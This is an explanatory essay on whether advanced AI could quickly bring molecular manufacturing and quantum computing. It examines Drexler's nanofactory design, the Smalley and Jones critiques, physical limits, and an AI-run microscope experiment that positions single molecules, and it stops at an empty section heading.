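# Could advanced AI bring molecular manufacturing and large quantum computers, and how far do physical limits constrain it?

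## The claim that AI will soon unlock radical technologies, and what could limit it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. Some forecasters expect it to bring, within a few years, technologies that have so far only been proposed or built at small scale. Their usual example is molecular manufacturing, the construction of products atom by atom. Another candidate is a large quantum computer, which could solve certain problems that no ordinary computer can solve in a useful time.

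Ajeya Cotra, who has researched AI and its likely effects since 2018, holds a strong version of this view. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, quote her forecast that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than people could. She thinks the agents would likely develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" "a year or two into this process".

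The period in that forecast starts when the superhuman agents exist, which is somewhat later than when AI takes over AI research. Cotra thinks the difference is small. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she counts AI research as fully automated once the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. In another post there, she expects only about a year between the point where AI matters more to AI research than people do and the point where human researchers only slow the work down.

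Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nanotechnology is the "canonical example" in such forecasts. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea of molecular manufacturing, gives a reason in two aphorisms in Edge's *Drexler's Law*: physical technology evolves toward the limits of physical law, and a technology near those limits must build with atomic precision. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reason similarly in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They regard any particular future technology as speculative, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits. Neither argument implies a date, because a technology heading for its physical limit could take two years or two centuries to arrive.

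*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* gives, as a "wild guess", a 1–2% chance that without transformative AI, advanced nanotechnology will arrive within a couple of decades. That estimate is compatible with Cotra's forecast only if AI makes an enormous difference.

### Two claims in one forecast

Denain and Ho split the forecast into two claims. The first is that once AI systems do all AI research, they quickly become far better than human experts. The second is that with enough such systems, the world can have nanotechnology and similar technologies within a few years. They find the first claim quite plausible but argue that the second has had very little scrutiny. In their view, the second must depend on how hard each technology is to develop, since some, such as nuclear weapons, are harder to make than others, such as axes, no matter who makes them.

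Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the population of AI systems at a given level of ability can grow about 25-fold a year, with 2.5-fold coming from additional hardware and tenfold from greater efficiency. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to fit a century of technological progress into that decade, allowing for discoveries becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human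 researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, laboratory equipment and trials that must run one after another would slow research, and they raise the required growth by a further factor of ten to account for this. They argue that AI could reduce these delays by devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best experiments, replacing some with simulations, and using robots to run more experiments in parallel. But the factor of ten is an assumption, and it is an average over all fields. They note that a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology while medicine and particle physics stood still. Even if every figure in the paper is right, the figures don't show whether nanotechnology would advance quickly or slowly.

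Some critics also doubt the claim about AI. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, thinks a shortage of physical resources for experiments limits discovery more than a shortage of scientists does. According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a podcast interview, McGrew estimates that AI researchers now use their chips at about 35% of the best possible efficiency for making discoveries, and that full automation might raise this to 90%. That would produce one large jump, after which the supply of chips would again limit the pace of discovery.

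The sharper disagreement is about what happens outside the data centre. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI systems better than any expert at remote work could use human labour to build robot bodies for themselves, and might run the factories that make their own chips within a year or two. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype of a humanlike robot and a hundred million or a billion affordable ones. He cites Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to build up its fleet. His caution about mass production is fair, but a first nanofactory or a first large quantum computer would not need a billion robots.

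### Exploratory engineering

Denain and Ho want people to study the claim about technology using exploratory engineering, an old method of working out from known physics whether a machine that cannot yet be built would work. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, ordinary design leads to a product, while exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce. Drexler calls the subject of exploratory engineering "the timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*.

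Spaceflight is the standard success. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 4.5 kilometres per second, so, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, a rocket must weigh about 12 times as much full as empty. That is difficult but conceivable, especially with several stages. With gunpowder, whose exhaust travels at about 1 kilometre per second, the rocket would have to weigh over 70,000 times as much full as empty. Tsiolkovsky did not know how to build the engines, tanks or guidance systems, according to a book review on Fourmilab, but he could show that no physical law ruled the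 journey out. His calculation could not have predicted when the first rocket would reach space, which happened 41 years after he made it.

To get closer to a date, Denain and Ho propose adding explicit assumptions about AI. The version of their essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, sets out the procedure:

- Define one technology concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward.
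- State what the AI can do. An analyst might assume systems that can replace any remote worker and need one H100, a data-centre chip, to run each copy, then fix their number, their speed and the machinery they control.
- Estimate how long those systems would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

The analyst then varies the assumptions, asking whether AI workers that think a hundred times faster than people would bring nanotechnology a hundred times sooner or only twice as soon. Denain and Ho know of one public example of such work, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that a robot workforce could double within weeks.

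They concede that their success stories are hand-picked and that a full list of failed attempts might look far worse. They also answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, arguing that if a billion AIs, each only as good as the top human experts, could build nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. The inference doesn't work in reverse, since smarter AIs might succeed where expert-level ones fail. A negative result would at least show which ability the forecast depends on.

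### What the two technologies would change

In molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, machines would guide reactive molecules into position so that the maker could specify where every atom goes. Atoms are a few tenths of a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, so a row of several hundred thousand would span a human hair. Factories that cut, melt or mould material move huge numbers of atoms at once without controlling where each one goes. Chemists do make molecules that are exact to the atom, but mostly by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Cells already do something like molecular manufacturing when they assemble proteins from genetic instructions, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse regard at least some forms of the technology as certainly possible. The wider ambition is a machine that could print almost any stable structure, from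 computer chips and targeted medicines to weapons, and perhaps the parts for another machine like itself. The best-known design is Drexler's proposed desktop "nanofactory". AI Impacts' *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* lists much cheaper goods, lower energy costs, stronger materials and faster growth in the stock of productive equipment among the likely effects.

A large quantum computer would change which calculations people can do. An ordinary computer works with bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical object with two states, such as a single charged atom or a small superconducting circuit, that can also be in a combination of both, with a weight *a* on 0 and a weight *b* on 1. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |*a*|² or 1 with probability |*b*|². Describing *n* qubits in full can take 2ⁿ weights, one for each string of 0s and 1s, so 300 qubits may need more numbers than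 there are atoms in the observable universe. A measurement yields only one string, so a quantum computer cannot try every answer at once and pick the best. But the weights can be negative as well as positive, and a quantum algorithm uses this to make wrong answers cancel, much as two waves cancel where crest meets trough. Researchers know how to gain a large advantage this way for a limited set of problems, including simulating molecules and materials and finding the prime factors of large numbers, a task whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption. A quantum computer would offer little for most everyday computing. It has to be large because qubits make frequent errors, and many of them must work together to act as one reliable qubit.

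### Four kinds of constraint

**The laws of physics** set limits that no design can exceed. A signal sent around the Earth's surface from London to Sydney takes at least 57 milliseconds, because nothing travels faster than light. More intelligence cannot change such a limit, but it can sometimes show that a supposed limit applies only to one method.

**Engineering limits** come from present materials, tools and know-how. A phone battery lasts about a day, although chemists know of reactions that could in principle store several times as much energy per kilogram. The review on Fourmilab describes a wide range of things that physics allows but nobody has done, such as building a particle accelerator around the equator, which would be feasible with unlimited funds and a few decades. Extra intelligence should help most with engineering limits, but progress also depends on cost and manufacturing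 skill.

**Physical trials can be slow** even when they are easy to run. A plant breeder who crosses two apple trees has to wait years for the seedlings to fruit. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, contrasts a programmer's command, which returns detailed error messages in milliseconds, with an order for a protein from a synthesis laboratory. How much such waits would delay nanotechnology depends largely on whether an AI could invent it in one attempt or would need a lot of trial and error. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person gains little while it waits for a sample, unless it can predict the result or run many trials at once.

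**The supply of energy and materials** limits how much anyone can build and how soon, even with a perfect design. McGrew gives the example, reported by InternetUA, of a bulldozer factory that needs bulldozers to clear its site. The eventual limit is probably high. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humans use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and that collecting sunlight from less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times present consumption. For a forecast of a year or two, how fast people or robots can build the collectors matters more than the eventual limit.

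Nanotechnology and quantum computing are useful tests of the claim that AI will soon unlock radical technologies because they are at different stages of development. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory, so the evidence comes from designs on paper and partial demonstrations: Drexler's nanofactory, AI-controlled placement of single atoms and molecules, and molecular machines built from proteins and DNA. Small quantum computers already exist, and engineers can count their qubits and measure their errors. The open questions are how to build a large one, how large it must be to break encryption, and which other calculations it would speed up. Three further cases concern limits on any technology that AI might invent: how long experiments take even in AI-run laboratories, the minimum energy a computation requires, and how fast an automated economy could copy itself.

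## Drexler's nanofactory: a design on paper

Drexler (1992) worked out the nanofactory in technical detail in *Nanosystems*. The factory would take in simple chemicals and produce large objects with nearly every atom in its intended place. The book builds on Drexler's 1991 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. Of the book's sixteen chapters, only the last two deal with how to get from present tools to such a machine; the rest cover the physics, the parts and the complete factory.

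Drexler's earlier popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), described a different kind of machine, the "assembler". Assemblers were free-standing robots, far smaller than a cell, that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. The nanofactory is closer to an ordinary factory, with conveyors, fixed machines and a controlling computer. Critics have often attacked the assembler, and Drexler has usually responded by defending the nanofactory instead.

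### From raw material to finished product

The process starts with a liquid containing small organic molecules. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists natural gas, propane and acetylene as possible raw materials, plus traces of other molecules to supply oxygen, nitrogen or silicon. Pockets at the factory's intake, each shaped to bind one kind of molecule, would pick the right ones out of the liquid and carry them inside. A pocket will sometimes let in the wrong molecule, so the design uses several in a row. If each pocket admitted one wrong molecule in a thousand, independently of the others, five in a row would reduce the share of wrong molecules to one in 10¹⁵.

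The inside of the nanofactory would be a vacuum. Machinery would attach each molecule to a handle and convert it into a reactive tip, a chemical group that bonds readily to whatever it touches. In a flask, such a group would soon react with something unwanted. The vacuum would prevent this by leaving nothing for the group to touch until the machinery pressed it against a chosen spot on the part being built.

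That pressing is called mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically holding reactive molecules in position. An illustration in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) shows how one such reaction could deposit carbon. The tip holds a carbon atom by a double bond and pushes it into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the atom attaches. The tip then twists 90 degrees, which breaks half of its double bond to the atom, and pulls away to break the other half.

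Most reactions would take place in mills. In a mill, a belt of identical tips runs past a belt of identical workpieces, and each pair meets at the same place and angle. Mills are fast, but each can only repeat one operation. They would make standard blocks 0.1 to 1 micrometre across, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that could copy themselves. Programmable robot arms would then join the blocks into larger parts and pass those to bigger, slower arms.

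Drexler calls this convergent assembly, and the complete factory has ten stages. Few stages are needed because each one multiplies the size of the part. In Drexler's illustration, robots build a car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots build each piece from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Ten such levels would handle 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, atoms, more than a car contains.

The parts would be made mainly of "diamondoid" materials, which are stiff solids with a dense network of strong bonds like diamond's. Drexler opens the book with a list of the resulting capabilities, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reproduced in a 2015 review. The table gives the most relevant capabilities and the error rate that Freitas and Merkle report for the book's robot arm.

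| Quantity | Claim |
|---|---|
| Precision in placing a reactive molecule | about 0.1 nanometres |
| Speed of one device | over 1 million operations a second |
| Errors | about 1 operation in 10¹⁵ |
| Time to build a 1-kilogram object | under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) |
| Time for the production system to double itself | under 10,000 seconds |
| Heat that cooling could remove from a cubic centimetre | about 100 kilowatts |
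| Strength of large components | over 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals, roughly 100 times structural steel |

The rate of a million operations a second follows from the machine's small size. A factory robot with an arm a metre long, moving at a metre a second, might complete one stroke a second. The arm in *Nanosystems* is about 100 nanometres long, ten million times shorter, so at the same speed it could complete ten million strokes a second.

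The figures for speed and output are also consistent. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. Placing them in an hour, one atom per operation, would take about 14 million billion arms. Each arm would contain about 4 million atoms, so together they would weigh only about a gram. The rest of the factory's weight could be mills, conveyors, computers, and power and cooling systems.

The weight of the whole factory is less clear. Freitas and Merkle describe the book's worked example as a machine of about a kilogram that produces a kilogram an hour, and so could copy itself in about an hour. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, cites the same part of the book but assumes a 10-kilogram factory with the same output. That factory would need ten hours to make its own weight, more than three times the doubling time in Drexler's list.

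Power use depends on how much energy each operation wastes. If every atom placed gave off one electronvolt of heat, a little over a quarter of the energy in a bond between two carbon atoms, a factory making a kilogram of product an hour would release about 2.2 kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle uses. A single factory could easily shed that heat, but billions of them, together with the machines they made, might release more than the Earth could tolerate. Freitas estimates that limit as the waste heat from only about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person.

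### Why the parts have to be stiff

Heat keeps every atom in motion. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, considers this motion a more serious limit on molecular machines than quantum uncertainty. If a molecule moves too far while a machine is holding it, it bonds in the wrong place.

A simple model gives the size of the problem. Treat the arm that holds the molecule as a spring. Moving the tip sideways by a distance *x* takes an energy of ½*k*ₛ*x*², where *k*ₛ is the arm's stiffness in newtons per metre. At temperature *T*, random thermal motion gives the spring an average energy of ½*kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement, σ:

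σ = √(*kT* ÷ *k*ₛ)

At room temperature (300 kelvin), *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms (about 0.15 nanometres), so the molecule stays close to its target. If the stiffness is only 0.1 newtons per metre, σ is 0.2 nanometres, and the molecule wanders over neighbouring atoms.

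Reducing σ tenfold cuts errors by much more than tenfold, because large displacements become rare very quickly as σ shrinks. The tip is off by more than a bond length, in a given direction, about 45% of the time with the floppy arm but less than once in ten trillion times with the stiff one. This rapid decline is how Drexler can arrive at error rates as small as 10⁻¹⁵, though the real rate also depends on how close the nearest unwanted reaction site is and how readily it reacts.

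An arm's stiffness depends on its material and shape. A solid diamond rod with the dimensions of Drexler's arm, 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, would have a bending stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre, compared with about 0.1 for a polyethylene rod of the same size. A real arm would be less stiff than the solid diamond rod because it has to contain joints and gears. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes an arm of this size with about 100 moving parts and no lubricant, since at that scale a molecule of lubricant would act like grit.

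Making the rod half as wide would cut its stiffness sixteenfold, which is why the arm is short and fat. Cooling is a poor substitute for stiffness because jitter falls only with the square root of temperature. To match a hundredfold gain in stiffness, the factory would have to run at 3 kelvin, colder than liquid helium normally is.

At an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, a kilogram of carbon would still contain about 50 billion misplaced atoms. Drexler once wrote that large products built with an error rate of one in a trillion would have "just a few atoms out of place", but that rate would misplace 50 trillion atoms in a kilogram. Almost all of them would be harmless in a solid block, but some would cause failures in a machine full of moving parts, so the design includes spare components that take over when others fail.

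### Why the speed depends on self-copying

A single molecular machine is too slow to make anything large. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) points out that one device adding a million atoms a second would need over a billion years to build a gram. The fast factory needs trillions of devices, and the only plausible way to get that many is for the devices to build one another.

Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's calculation for a free-standing replicator. Its arms, tape readers, chemical processors and simple computer contain fewer than 150 million atoms, which Drexler rounds up to a billion to be safe. Working at a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes.

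A machine made of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so a kilogram of these machines would contain about 5 × 10¹⁶ of them. Growing from one machine to that many takes about 56 doublings, because 2⁵⁶ is about 7 × 10¹⁶. At 1,000 seconds each, 56 doublings take just under 16 hours. A single machine that built only products, instead of copies of itself, would need well over a trillion years to make a kilogram of them.

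The result holds under quite pessimistic assumptions about copying speed and failures. If copying took a week instead of 17 minutes, the first kilogram would take 56 weeks. If half the copies didn't work, the population would grow by 50% per cycle instead of doubling, and the kilogram would take about 26 hours. But at one atom a second, a single copy would take 32 years.

The calculation leaves out most of what would make the project hard:

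- Raw material has to reach every machine. In the last 17 minutes the population must absorb half a kilogram of sorted molecules, and machines in the middle of the crowd are far from the supply.
- Heat has to get out. At one electronvolt per atom, the last doubling gives off about 4 kilowatts, from machines packed into a few hundred cubic centimetres.
- Faults can pass from one generation to the next. Freitas and Merkle report that the simplest assembler in *Nanosystems*, with about 20 million atoms, could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations. That still means a mistake in roughly one copy out of five. A billion-atom machine with the same error rate would average ten mistakes per copy.
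- Somebody has to build the first machine by other means.

Phoenix deals with several of these omissions, including power, cooling, radiation damage and reliability, and adds the time needed to get from one small fabricator to a full factory. Better design could plausibly solve the problems of supply, heat and faults. The first machine is a different sort of problem, since the 16 hours do not begin until it exists. (The growth of a whole automated economy, which also has to copy mines and power stations, is a separate calculation.)

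### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic of the proposal was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he raised two objections. His first was that an assembler must control every atom near the reaction site, perhaps ten, to control a reaction. Each atom would need its own finger, and fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit in such a small space. His second was that the fingers are too sticky, because an atom will bond to the finger that holds it and not come off.

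Drexler replied that his design has no such fingers. The machine holds a molecule by its handle, and the molecule's atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, adds that a working tip may need only about three atoms at its end, as when researchers attach a carbon monoxide molecule to a microscope tip. To release its cargo, the tip must either hold it less tightly than the workpiece does or break its own bond by twisting and pulling. Laboratory instruments have picked up and put down single atoms, so sticking is not an absolute barrier.

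Drexler and Smalley debated in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. In his introduction, Baum framed the question as whether assemblers are physically possible. Smalley accepted Drexler's point about single atoms but said larger building blocks would need even more fingers. He then raised a better objection. An assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme, a large molecule that surrounds its target and guides the reaction, but enzymes need water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. He asked Drexler what chemistry could do an enzyme's work without water.

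Drexler answered that machinery can do much of what an enzyme does. Fixed groups next to the reaction site can imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. Holding two molecules at the best angle lets them collide over a trillion times a second, so a tenth of a microsecond allows 100,000 attempts at a reaction. Keeping all other molecules away prevents most side reactions. He also noted that chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors without water, by letting hot gases react on a surface.

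Smalley rejected this in his closing letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably by mechanical positioning.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley's "short list" objection is harder to dismiss, because theory alone can't show how many reactions work. But a nanofactory would not need many reactions. It could do a lot with a few dependable ones that built diamond, including diamond machine parts. Rintamaki cites a 2008 theoretical study that proposed a minimal set of tools for building diamond this way, and reports that no published experiments directly follow it up. Experiments have got further with other materials, mostly silicon and metal surfaces.

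### Jones and the physics of small things

Richard Jones, a British physicist who wrote *Soft Machines*, objects instead that Drexler's machines look too much like shrunken versions of large ones. At the scale of nanometres, surfaces attract one another strongly, friction matters more and everything is in constant random motion, called Brownian motion. Living cells have evolved to exploit these conditions. Their molecular machines are soft, work in water and use the random motion to bring parts together, whereas a rigid machine has to resist it.

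Surfaces matter more at small scales because smaller objects have more surface relative to their volume. A cube 100 nanometres across has 100,000 times as much surface per unit of volume as a cube one centimetre across. Jones has warned that atoms at the surface of a tiny diamond may not stay where the designer put them, because in very small diamond spheres the outer layer or two rearranges into graphite. A commenter in *the hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on LessWrong, replied with the example of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond capped with hydrogen atoms, which can melt at 270°C and crystallise again without turning into graphite. The example shows that a capped surface can be very stable, but not that a surface would stay stable during construction, when the machinery has to leave some sites uncapped so that new atoms can attach.

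The usual answer to friction is careful bearing design. Freitas and Merkle trace it to 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry, and to Drexler's analysis of 1987. At this scale a smooth surface is a row of atomic bumps. If the bumps on a shaft fit the hollows in its sleeve, the shaft locks, like two egg boxes pressed together. If the numbers of bumps don't match, some atoms climb while others descend, and the forces nearly cancel, which removes most of the force needed to start the shaft turning. Moving parts still lose some energy to vibrations in the material, and Drexler spends a chapter estimating those losses.

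The vacuum removes part of the Brownian motion, since no water molecules hit the machinery. The solid parts still vibrate, as the jitter formula describes. Probe microscopes routinely position their tips to atomic precision at room temperature, so thermal motion does not rule out such control, although those instruments are enormous compared with a nanoscale arm. Rintamaki thinks *Nanosystems* already answers Jones's criticisms on positioning, mechanosynthesis and error correction in detail, but a critic in the comments under Jones's *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* wrote that the book lacks sufficient detail even on diamond, the material it treats most fully.

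Jones's objection to the route is stronger than his objection to the physics. Drexler's plan is to start with soft machines that assemble themselves in liquid, then use the control they give over where reactions happen to build progressively stiffer machines. In an interview with Open Philanthropy, Jones doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones. The builders must change both the material and the environment along the way, because protein machines work in water but are not stiff enough, while diamond machines need a vacuum and precise tips. Drexler's last chapter sketches stages for this transition, but nobody has carried one out.

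### No known law forbids it, but nobody knows how to build it

Official reviews have been cautious. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the Society's report dealt with the subject, and those pages apparently addressed the earlier assembler idea.

The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review that Congress requested, took the proposal more seriously. Its committee accepted that Drexler's arguments use established science, and compared them to Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets. It identified no specific flaw in the calculations, but concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

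The committee's main reason was the shortage of experiments. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but "does not tell one how to build it". This is true of many of the parts in *Nanosystems*, because making them would require tools made of such parts. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the key steps. It also observed that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, industry would reach atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046. Patterning a flat surface that finely is still far from building a three-dimensional machine.

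Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, the scientist Adam Marblestone and Philip Moriarty, a physicist who has worked on mechanosynthesis. It found no generally accepted proof or refutation. Most of the five thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle, though Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler and Phoenix thought a powerful version might take as little as a decade, with substantial funding and agreement on a route. The other three expected it to take longer.

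They also disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler blamed a lack of consensus about whether the technology is feasible and how to pursue it, while Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. How much AI could help depends on the cause. If the field has lacked people and a coordinated plan, millions of AI engineers could supply both. If the obstacle has been getting difficult experiments to work, AI engineers would help less, unless they could choose much better experiments or predict the results.

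Rintamaki divides the remaining work into five milestones: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and a first object large enough to see. Laboratories have reached only the first. He finds Drexler's mathematics good enough "to be interesting", but suspects real machines would be slower and weaker than Drexler suggests.

Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant doctorate, put probabilities on these judgements in 2022, while warning that they were rough and unstable. Living cells show only that simple molecular assembly is possible. Snodin gave a 50% chance that a far more complex system of stiff machines in a vacuum is possible at all. If it is, he gave a 10–50% chance that it could also be cheap and productive, which makes 5–25% overall. He counted a system as productive if a kilogram of machinery could make a kilogram of product within three days, about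 70 times slower than the factory in *Nanosystems*. His estimate rose to 20–70% when he included other designs that might do the same job, such as ones with softer parts.

Snodin guessed that the field had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. His median arrival date, if the technology is possible, was around 2110, though he noted that transformative AI could bring it much closer. He also made the 1–2% "wild guess" for arrival without such AI. One commenter called that figure astonishingly high and put the chance below one in 10,000.

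Snodin estimated a roughly 3% chance that transformative AI would come first and then develop advanced nanotechnology before 2040. He multiplied three guesses: a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that AI would then develop it before 2040. He invited readers to substitute their own numbers, and the 16% now looks much too low. Raising it to 100% and keeping the other two guesses gives 20%. If AI arrived early, it would have more time to develop the technology, which would raise the 40%. But faster research can't raise the 50%, because that depends only on what physics and chemistry allow.

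## Placing single atoms and molecules under AI control

Scanning probe microscopes are the obvious tools for building the first molecular machine because they can already put a chosen atom in a chosen place. AI now runs some of these microscopes, but so far it has mostly used them to slide loosely held molecules around on cold metal. A nanofactory would have to make strong bonds at chosen sites. Laboratories have recently made progress on such bonds, mainly through better chemistry and instruments rather than AI.

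### How a microscope moves a molecule

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip less than a nanometre above a surface that conducts electricity. When the operator applies a small voltage, electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling. The current *I* falls exponentially with the width of the gap, *d*:

*I* ∝ e^(−2κ*d*)

For a typical metal, κ is about 11 per nanometre, so widening the gap by 0.1 nanometres cuts the current about ninefold. As the microscope sweeps the tip back and forth, it adjusts the tip's height to keep the current steady. A map of those heights gives an image of the surface.

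Most of the current flows through whichever atom on the tip sticks out furthest, so a misshapen tip can still work. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) shows an electron microscope picture of a badly mangled tip that had imaged single atoms and moved caesium atoms precisely.

To move a molecule with a scanning tunneling microscope, the operator places the tip above it and sets a higher current and a lower voltage. This brings the tip closer, until its pull or push can overcome the forces holding the molecule in place. The tip then moves sideways, the molecule hops along with it from site to site, and the tip lifts away. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM first positioned single atoms this way in 1990, using xenon on nickel.

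The molecule may stay where it is, move the wrong way or clump together with another one. The surface also drifts slowly relative to the tip, so a position measured a few minutes earlier may be wrong by the width of an atom or more. The worst problem is that the tip works so close to the surface that it can gain or lose atoms, which may change the images it produces and how it moves molecules. The operator then has to repair it, often by pressing it into the surface until it happens to work again.

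### The Oak Ridge experiment

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, automated most of this work. They scattered carbon monoxide molecules on copper, in a vacuum at 9.7 kelvin, and had a program repeat four steps:

1. The microscope scans the surface, and an image-recognition network called YOLO, trained on about 100 labelled images, finds the molecules.
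2. An assignment algorithm pairs molecules with target sites so that the total distance is as short as possible. With more than about ten molecules the pairings kept changing between scans, so the program freezes the pairings of the molecules it is not currently moving.
3. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from scored attempts, chooses the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip.
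4. The tip drags the molecule, the microscope scans again, and the program scores the move.

A molecule that reaches its target earns 100 points. Otherwise the score is:

score = 10 × (1 − distance still to go ÷ distance at the start)

A molecule that covers four of the five nanometres to its target therefore scores 8 points, and one that ends up further away than it started gets a negative score. In the first structure, the program counted a molecule as arrived if it was within 0.3 nanometres of the target, about the width of a copper atom.

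The agent first learned from recorded moves with randomly chosen settings. Few of those moves succeeded, so the researchers added data from the range that experts preferred, with low voltages and high currents. The agent then kept learning on the live microscope and settled on the same range, so to some extent it rediscovered what the experts already knew. After the researchers fitted a new tip and retrained the agent, it adapted by choosing faster movements.

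Ordinary programming handled several of the other problems. To correct for drift, the software treats one molecule as a fixed anchor, measures how far it seems to have moved, and shifts the scanning area to match. It ignores any correction much larger than the average drift, because a noisy image could otherwise make the tip wander across the surface. When a molecule gets stuck, the software aims beyond the target. If that fails, it pulls the molecule along a row of copper atoms, where moving takes less energy.

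The largest structure had 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a triangular grid on copper. Electrons move almost freely along the surface, but the molecules disturb them. The open spaces in the grid form a honeycomb, like the carbon atoms in graphene, so electrons confined there should behave somewhat as they do in graphene. The team confirmed this by finding a dip in conductance at about 80 millivolts, the signature of a Dirac point.

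This grid took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, according to the laboratory's announcement, which appeared as AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). The announcement says the AI worked throughout without a human operator, but later says people had to step in to repair the tip. Narasimha and colleagues more accurately call their method semi-automated.

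The experiment doesn't show how much the learning helped, because the researchers compared their agent with randomly chosen settings rather than with a skilled operator or a good set of fixed settings. Automatic assembly also predates deep learning in this field. In 2014, researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, described a microscope that built carbon monoxide lattices autonomously. Soon afterwards, another group made a kilobyte memory from individually placed atomic vacancies, which took many thousands of automated moves, according to Alonso Perez and colleagues.

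### Forty minutes per molecule

Placing 37 molecules in 25 hours took an average of about 40 minutes and 24 attempts per molecule. A milligram of carbon contains about 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms. At 40 minutes per atom, one microscope would need about 4 million billion years to place them all, nearly 300,000 times the age of the universe.

A single move takes roughly one minute, according to AZoNano. Even if better software made every move succeed the first time and eliminated all other delays, the work would go only 40 times faster, and the milligram would still take 95 trillion years. Finishing it in one year would require about 100 trillion tips working in parallel.

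A first machine could be much smaller than a milligram, however. At one atom a minute, a single tip could place the 20 million atoms of Drexler's simplest assembler in 38 years, and 100 tips could do it in under five months. That is slow but not absurd, and once the machine existed it could build the next one. The harder question is whether a microscope can make the right bonds in three dimensions 20 million times.

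### From sliding molecules to making bonds

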